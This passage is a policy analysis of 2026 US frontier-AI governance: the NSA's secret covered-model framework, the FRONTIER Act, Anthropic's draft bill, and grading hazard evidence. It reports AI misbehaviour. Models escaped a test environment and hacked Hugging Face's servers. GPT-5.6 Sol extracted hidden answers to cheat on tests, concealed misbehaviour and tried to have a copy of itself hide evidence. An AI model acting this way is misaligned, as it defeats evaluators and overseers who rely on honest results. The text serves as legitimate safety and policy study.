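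The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. This wording is ambiguous because the order's previous sentence mentions both setting the threshold and designating models. Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it to mean that the director designates each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director both sets the standard and applies it.

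Officials must also "maintain" the benchmark, presumably so that it keeps up with frontier models, as Cooley notes. They can therefore move the threshold without waiting for new legislation.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order puts those 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

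Early access is meant to let defenders fix their systems first. Another section of the order directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get covered frontier models where appropriate. A designation can therefore affect when different groups get access to a powerful model.

The final clause of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

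### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended.

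The White House did not plan to release the framework and would give the details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order neither requires officials to publish the framework nor makes it classified.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning the developer does not publish it for others to run. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready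 for release instead of early versions.

These conditions don't match the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. A model might meet the NSA's benchmark and still not be covered because a competitor had overtaken it, much as a model can stop meeting the EU's test of high-impact capabilities. The condition about national security could also turn a hazard test into a risk test. An official might decide, for example, that a model with strong hacking abilities posed little risk because its developer had good safeguards. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework allows this.

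Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. It also sought a preliminary injunction, because new models were going through the review every few weeks under rules that outsiders could not see. The government still had not released the framework when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

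By early December 2026, neither the government nor any developer appeared to have publicly named a model as a covered frontier model. The government reviewed some models over the summer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July. But that review took place before officials had finished the framework, so it doesn't show that the NSA designated the model.

The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, which six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced for it in December, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year. These steps concern how the companies monitor their models and don't determine which models the order covers.

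### The exemption for open models

The order does not exempt open models, whose files anyone can download and run. Section 3 refers to "AI models" in general, and only reports about the framework mention an exemption.

Those reports are fairly good evidence. Axios's sources said the framework excluded open models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the same. The two reports may not be fully independent, because some of the sources may have been in the same meetings.

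If the exemption exists only in the framework, officials could remove it without a new executive order, and the public might not find out. The order's wording would also still let the NSA designate an open model. The reported framework has no procedure for open models, so it is unclear what would follow such a designation.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving open models out. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best US models, and many come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to give unreleased models to the NSA. A private review also achieves little once a model is released and anyone can have a copy. Axios's sources described a clause in the framework that rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release.

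None of this justifies exempting an open model before its release. A review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones of equal ability, because developers can't recall published files. If open models catch up in hacking ability, the framework would cover only the models that developers can recall.

The exemption also shows why the government's reasons matter. Axios reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, met Trump and the commerce secretary in the week before the 4 August meetings, which Nvidia staff attended. This doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the exemption, and officials may have had the reasons above in mind. But if the government had published the exemption with an explanation, people could judge it on its merits.

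### The case for a secret test

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that a public one would help attackers. Even Hickok, who criticises the order's secrecy, grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Suppose the test covered attacks on power grids but not on hospital software. A foreign intelligence service that knew this could look for models good at attacking hospital software, since the NSA would probably have missed them. A realistic test may also include unfixed software flaws, so publishing the test would reveal the flaws.

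Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to fail it. Hiding the threshold helps too, because a developer that knew the threshold could weaken its model just enough to score below it.

Participating developers learn something about the threshold from each result, which weakens this second argument. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a developer can predict its models' scores. It submits a version that should score 50. If the NSA designates it, the threshold is 50 or lower, and the developer next submits a version that should score 25. Each result halves the range, so five results would narrow it to about 3 points. In practice, a developer that hadn't seen the tasks couldn't predict its scores so well, and the NSA could refuse to test so many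 versions. The NSA would still need to limit what it tells the developers it works with.

The case for secrecy is strong for the test tasks and reasonable for the threshold, but much weaker for the framework. Rules on confidentiality or on how to ask for a review wouldn't help a developer train a model to fail a test. Some passages, such as those on where the government stores unreleased models, might help someone steal the models, but the government could redact those passages and publish the rest.

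Many critics would accept that. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. Much of the dispute is therefore about the framework rather than the benchmark. The White House has offered little defence of withholding the framework. The official who announced its completion made no security argument in saying that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

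### Can anyone tell whether the threshold is applied consistently?

Hickok objects that small companies, researchers and journalists can't know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. She adds that even a model's developers may not know this without security clearances.

If the NSA designated one company's model but not a competitor's similar model, outsiders could not tell why. The competitor's model may have scored lower, or the competitor may never have submitted it. The NSA may have raised the threshold between the two decisions, as it is free to do when the frontier moves, or officials may have favoured the competitor. Superfund scoresheets, by contrast, would usually show the reason.

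The public also can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, as Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Protect Democracy's complaint gives the example of OpenAI models that escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. But the people now working on safeguards can't know whether the government tests for this kind of failure, so they can't point out the gap if it doesn't.

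The NSA's director faces real checks even when a programme is secret. The director has to consult several other officials, and the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can see classified material, oversee the agency. But as Hickok points out, the order doesn't require anyone to send Congress even an unclassified summary. The officials whom the director consults also work for the same president, so they may be poor protection against a decision the White House wants for political reasons. The Federation of American Scientists would add assessors from outside the deciding agencies.

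Even before the order, testing agreements between a Commerce Department agency, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did publish some reports on models. Administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Those reports could have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's decisions.

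The government could publish its conclusions while keeping the details secret. The NSA and two other agencies did this in their December statement on cryptography, which The Paypers reported gave an overall judgement of the threat without identifying the systems at risk. The NSA could similarly publish the number of models it has tested and designated, or the names of the designated models, without revealing the test tasks.

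### Large companies and small ones

The largest developers commented on the framework before officials finished it, while most other companies haven't seen it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but both accounts could be true if the administration invited only a few.

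The 28 organisations argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them shape regulation in their favour. A large developer can plan a launch around a 30-day review and prepare its paperwork in advance, but a smaller one approaching the frontier might not know to plan for one. A month's delay could also cost the smaller developer more, because it has fewer other products to sell in the meantime.

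The administration's defenders could answer that most small companies don't need the rules. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and the White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. It also makes sense to start by consulting the companies whose models are most likely to qualify.

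That is a fair defence of how officials drafted the framework, but not of keeping it from everyone else afterwards. The rules also affect companies that will never build a frontier model. A software company might want early access to one as a trusted partner, to find flaws in its own products before attackers do, but there are no public criteria for applying. If a competitor gets access and the company doesn't, it can't find out why.

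### How voluntary the scheme is

Under the order, a developer can refuse to take part without penalty. Several critics nonetheless regard the scheme as binding in practice, including Conner, who calls it a "de facto" licensing system. They have three main reasons.

The first is export controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause against licensing doesn't mention them, and considers a model designated for its cyber capabilities a strong candidate for them. The government had already used them in June to halt two Anthropic models. A developer might therefore cooperate to avoid export controls. But designation could also make them more likely, which would be a reason not to submit a model.

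The second is procurement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer went through the review. The order doesn't provide for this, and there is no public evidence that any agency has done it. Still, Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials are willing to use the government's power as a customer against an AI company.

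The third is that voluntary standards can affect what courts and customers expect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that commitments like the September accord can, over time, shape ideas of reasonable conduct even for companies that didn't sign. The framework could have the same effect. If a developer didn't submit a model for review and the model was later used in a cyberattack, the victims' lawyers would probably ask why. But a court would find it hard to treat secret rules as a standard that every careful company should have known.

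The Congressional Research Service has nearly the opposite concern: that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate, or if officials define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. Both concerns can be right because they apply to different companies. A developer with large federal contracts and many foreign customers has strong reasons to cooperate, but one that gives away its model or has no federal business has few. The NSA might not be able to test that developer's model until the day of release, too late for a 30-day head start.

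Whether the scheme is really voluntary also affects its legal basis. Protect Democracy complains that the government hasn't named a statute that authorises the review. This may not matter much if developers can freely refuse, since the government generally doesn't need a specific statute to accept a company's offer to let it test a product. But if a developer that refused would lose contracts or exports, the government is in effect regulating AI models and would need to show where Congress gave it the power to do so. Without seeing the framework, a court would have trouble deciding whether developers can freely refuse.

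## Intervention only on a finding of imminent danger

Some legislators and companies would give the government explicit power to halt an AI model, but only after it finds that the model poses an imminent danger of catastrophe. On this view, no agency needs a standing list of hazardous models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes this approach, as does a bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico made public in October.

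Both texts would give the government some information before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and would require the larger ones to pay for yearly audits and join a public register. But the register would list companies rather than models, and the bill would not label any model as hazardous before an emergency order.

### The two tests compared

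The table's left column is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the right column is based on press accounts of Anthropic's draft, mainly CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Element | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
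| Cause | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; escape from the control of the developer or a user | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control |
| Timing | "Present or impending" | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Outside evaluator's report | Within 72 hours of determining that the danger exists | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
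| Who can halt the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal bodies | Barred from restricting a model on the same ground | Barred from suspending a model |

The harm figures match those in California law's definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal differ more on causes. A model that helped someone make nerve gas could meet the Act's test but not Anthropic's, which apparently doesn't cover chemical weapons. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework had a fourth category, AI that speeds up AI development. That category isn't among the reported grounds for a halt.

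Both approaches still depend on a fixed compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. The orders could not cover a model trained with less compute, even if it had the same dangerous ability, unless it was trained largely on the outputs of a model already under an order. Anthropic's June framework set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

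The biggest difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is who has to act first. Under the Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary 30 more to decide, so nearly all of the order's 45 days could pass before the developer had a final order to challenge. Until then, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the Commerce Department would need to have its evidence ready.

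### What evidence would meet the tests

Suppose a developer tests a model, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, on a copy of the software that runs a regional power grid. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and shuts down the simulated grid without human help, though it has not harmed anyone.

The test establishes the capability. To meet the FRONTIER Act's standard, the Secretary would also need evidence about the scale of the harm, such as how many real grids use the software and how many people died in comparable blackouts. The bill counts damage to tangible and intangible property but excludes falls in share prices. It doesn't specify whether business lost during a blackout counts, which could decide whether the damage passed $1 billion.

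The Secretary would then have to show how the harm could happen. If the model might attack on its own, the test results fit the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks. If criminals might direct it, the Secretary would probably have to rely on the clause about cyber weapons, which covers only assistance that isn't publicly available. The Secretary would then need to compare the model with the hacking tools and open models that criminals can already get.

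Imminence is harder to establish, partly because the bill's definition is ambiguous. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "present" and "impending" describe the risk, not the disaster. A broad reading would cover any model that poses a foreseeable and material risk today, even if an attack is unlikely this year. A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that the disaster itself must be near.

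If the grid-hacking model is on an isolated machine and the developer has no plans to release it, the evidence of imminence is weak on either reading. If the developer plans to release it next week and testers got past its safeguards in an afternoon, the risk is impending on the broad reading, though nobody has shown that an attack is coming. If the model is already public and the developer's logs show a user probing the same grid software, the evidence is strong on both readings.

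At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal procurement rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief. A court might adopt that meaning, which sets a fairly low bar, and the Secretary could then probably halt the model in the week before its release. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft don't include a standard of proof or a definition of "imminent". A judge who gave the word its everyday meaning might refuse to act before the release but agree once there was evidence in the logs that someone was preparing an attack.

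Both tests set a minimum size for the disaster but no minimum probability. A model with a 60 per cent chance of causing $900 million in damage next week, but no deaths or injuries, would meet neither test. One with a 2 per cent chance of causing $20 billion in damage might qualify, although its expected damage is lower ($400 million versus $540 million).

The FRONTIER Act's only rule about the quality of the evidence is that, if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This would make findings easier to check, but the Secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any methods.

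### The halt of June 2026

The federal government has already caused a developer to take frontier models offline, without using either test. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 halted access to both models from 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

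Export control is a legal ground for a halt, but it doesn't show what the danger was. Neither The News International nor CNA reports which ability or incident worried officials, what evidence they had, or what changed in 18 days. Export controls normally restrict transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so it is unclear why access stopped altogether. Anthropic may have had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. Without the government's reasons, outsiders can't judge whether the models would have met the FRONTIER Act's test or Anthropic's.

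Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic the preliminary basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. The public could have learned little, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders and decisions to rescind an order, but not provisional orders. If an 18-day halt ended in a rescission, the public would see the explanation only once the halt was over. A provisional order that expired might never become public.

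The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would have barred the June restrictions only if officials had imposed them substantially for that reason. An official could avoid the rule by citing a different concern, such as foreign spies using the model.

### The case for a high bar

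The main argument for waiting is that people should be free to build and use a technology until the government can show that it is about to do serious harm. Designation burdens every listed model, including those that never hurt anyone, and some of that burden falls on their users. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte said regulation has to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". A regime that acts only in emergencies would probably produce few false positives.

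Perhaps the best reason for a high bar is that it also protects against political misuse. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to name a specific kind of disaster and produce evidence that a particular model could cause it. The legal test would be public, unlike the NSA's classified threshold. This protection looks valuable after the events of 2026, when Hegseth moved against Anthropic after a dispute over military contracts and the June restrictions came with little explanation.

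Anthropic's draft offers more of this protection than the FRONTIER Act. A federal judge has life tenure, but the President can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and the Secretary could halt a model for weeks before a court reviewed the evidence. The FRONTIER Act relies more on time limits for its orders.

### Objections and replies

Proof of imminent danger may come too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have to report several kinds of incident even if they caused no harm, such as the theft of a model's files or a loss of control. The Commerce Department could therefore learn that a model had broken out of its test environment and still lack the power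 to restrict it.

The bill would put some pressure on developers before a finding of imminent danger. Very large developers would have to hire an outside evaluator and answer its recommendations within 14 days. The bill sets no specific penalty for an answer that the evaluator considers inadequate, but it does tell officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The strength of this earlier pressure would depend largely on those rules.

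Defenders can reply that "impending" leaves room to act before a release, and that an order can cover development and internal use. The Secretary could also restrict a model without stopping it, for example by barring one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard. But this flexibility helps only after the Secretary has found an imminent catastrophic risk, so it doesn't address Fathom's concern about models that are worrying but don't justify that finding.

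Delay matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's files. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. Even for closed models, an order works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two other representatives introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down, according to WLRN.

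Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The draft's reported ban on action by other federal bodies supports this. The government halted two models in June under existing law, and the draft might have prevented that. People who think the June restrictions were an abuse will see this as an advantage, but a ban that covers every reason for suspending a model goes further than is needed to prevent false claims of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban is a better compromise, even though officials could evade it.

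Critics also object that Anthropic would be regulated by a bill it wrote. The company had other interests at stake when it set out its June framework, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* argues that letting AI companies pay their own evaluators creates a conflict of interest. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would also have developers hire their evaluators, but it would let the government revoke an evaluator's licence for inadequate work.

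Anthropic's interest is a good reason to read the draft closely, but it doesn't show that the provisions are wrong. The harm thresholds came from California, and a company spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The provisions that depart from the House bill in developers' favour deserve the most suspicion, especially the shorter list of causes and the wider ban on other agencies.

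### What became of the proposals by December 2026

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and for some provisions to the science committee, on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December. But in November, Trahan was reportedly still reworking the bill.

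Anthropic's draft never became a formal bill in its original form. Four days after Politico published it, the company said it would revise the text in response to criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 5 November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. That is consistent with Anthropic's October draft, which gave the Department only a narrow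 role in a halt.

In September, the senators were considering a duty of care. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. This would answer part of Fathom's objection, because the Secretary could demand proof before any catastrophe was imminent. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill in mid-September, but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

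President Trump may be a bigger obstacle than the disagreements over imminence. He said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggests he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. If Congress passes nothing, officials who want to halt a model will have to rely on powers such as the export controls they used in June.

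## Can evidence that an AI model is hazardous be graded?

Officials who want to designate or halt a model have to decide how strong the evidence against it is, whichever legal power they use. IARC has faced the same problem with suspected carcinogens since the early 1970s. Its current rules for grading evidence, adopted in 2019, are mature, and a regulator could borrow a good deal from them.

### How IARC grades evidence of cancer

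IARC's experts grade three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" if the studies link the agent to cancer and are good enough to rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding occurs when something else explains the result, such as smoking among workers who handle a chemical. The evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the experts can't rule out chance, bias or confounding, and "inadequate" if the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too few to support a conclusion.

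Sufficient evidence from animal studies usually means more malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent acts on the body. The experts look for ten characteristics that known carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. They call the evidence strong if results agree across several experimental systems, and they note whether it comes from exposed people, human cells or only other systems.

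A published rule then combines the three grades:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
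| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Less than strong | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other systems, or weaker | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |

Most other agents go into Group 3, "not classifiable". An agent can also reach Group 2A because it belongs to the same mechanistic class as a known or probable carcinogen, and experts can discount animal tumours if strong evidence shows that they arise in a way that doesn't happen in humans.

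Three IARC classifications from meetings in 2018 and 2019, some held before the current rules, illustrate the scheme. IARC put styrene, a chemical used to make plastics, in Group 2A based on limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence. It also put a related chemical, styrene-7,8-oxide, in 2A, although the human evidence was inadequate. Quinoline also had inadequate human evidence and sufficient animal evidence, along with strong evidence that it damages DNA, but IARC put it in 2B. Under the 2019 rule, the difference between the last two classifications would depend on whether the strong mechanistic evidence came from human cells.

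The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Researchers have often barely studied the agents in Group 3, and placing an agent there isn't a finding that it is safe.

Applying the rule still takes judgement. Experts have to decide whether a study has ruled out confounding, and agencies have disagreed about some substances, such as the weedkiller glyphosate. IARC's experts can also depart from the rule in exceptional cases if they explain why. But a reader can see which grade the experts gave each kind of evidence and which line of the table led to the result.

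Researchers have not agreed on a scheme for grading evidence that an AI model is hazardous. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute a notable lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. Still, the evidence available for AI loosely parallels IARC's three kinds. Real incidents and trials with people resemble human studies, simulated attacks resemble animal studies, and benchmarks resemble mechanistic evidence because they measure the underlying skills that would make harm possible.

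### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is easy to repeat and to use for comparing models, but the result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

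| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by METR's usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A regulator with a cut-off of 40 hours would designate the model under two of the rules but not under the usual one.

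METR usually scores cheating as a failure, which makes sense for measuring software skill because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But a regulator looking for hazards should also consider the cheating itself. A model that exploits flaws in its own test has some ability to hack and will break rules, and a simple "fail" would hide both facts.

METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because it depends partly on the developer's data and assumes the model doesn't depart far from the trend.

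Benchmarks can also become too easy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of short cyber tasks. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. Such a result is good evidence that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but it can't distinguish a model slightly above that level from one far above it.

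### Probing by experts

Experts can also examine a model directly by questioning it, trying to provoke bad behaviour and reading its reasoning. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a benchmark for. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions, and told METR about incidents inside the company. Based on this information and its own observations, METR reported that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

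Such a finding is hard to dismiss, because one well-documented example proves that the behaviour occurs. A report that finds no misbehaviour proves much less. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour, and said it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test it was taking.

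Feakins and colleagues criticise developers for arguing that a model is safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout the design process, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. On this view, probing a model can supply evidence of hazard, but to show that the model is safe, a developer also needs evidence about how it was built.

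Expert reports also depend on the terms of access. METR conducted its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on unpublished information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A grading scheme should probably record such terms next to the grade, much as IARC publishes its experts' interests.

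### Simulated attacks

Real cyberattacks require many steps in the right order, which tests of single skills can't capture. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

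One success proves that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The simulation was also easier to attack than many real targets. AISI gave the model network access at the start, there were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI sets a good example by limiting its conclusion to what the test supports. It concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, and that it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

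A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. A grade should therefore specify the model's version, because a grade that gives only the model's name could be out of date within weeks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But similar results could mean either that people were too worried about Mythos or not worried enough about GPT-5.5. The comparison can't settle which, because it measures the two models against each other instead of against real targets.

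### Randomised trials

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and a model that answers expert questions well may be little help with that. Researchers can test how much a model helps by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind.

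The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

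Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

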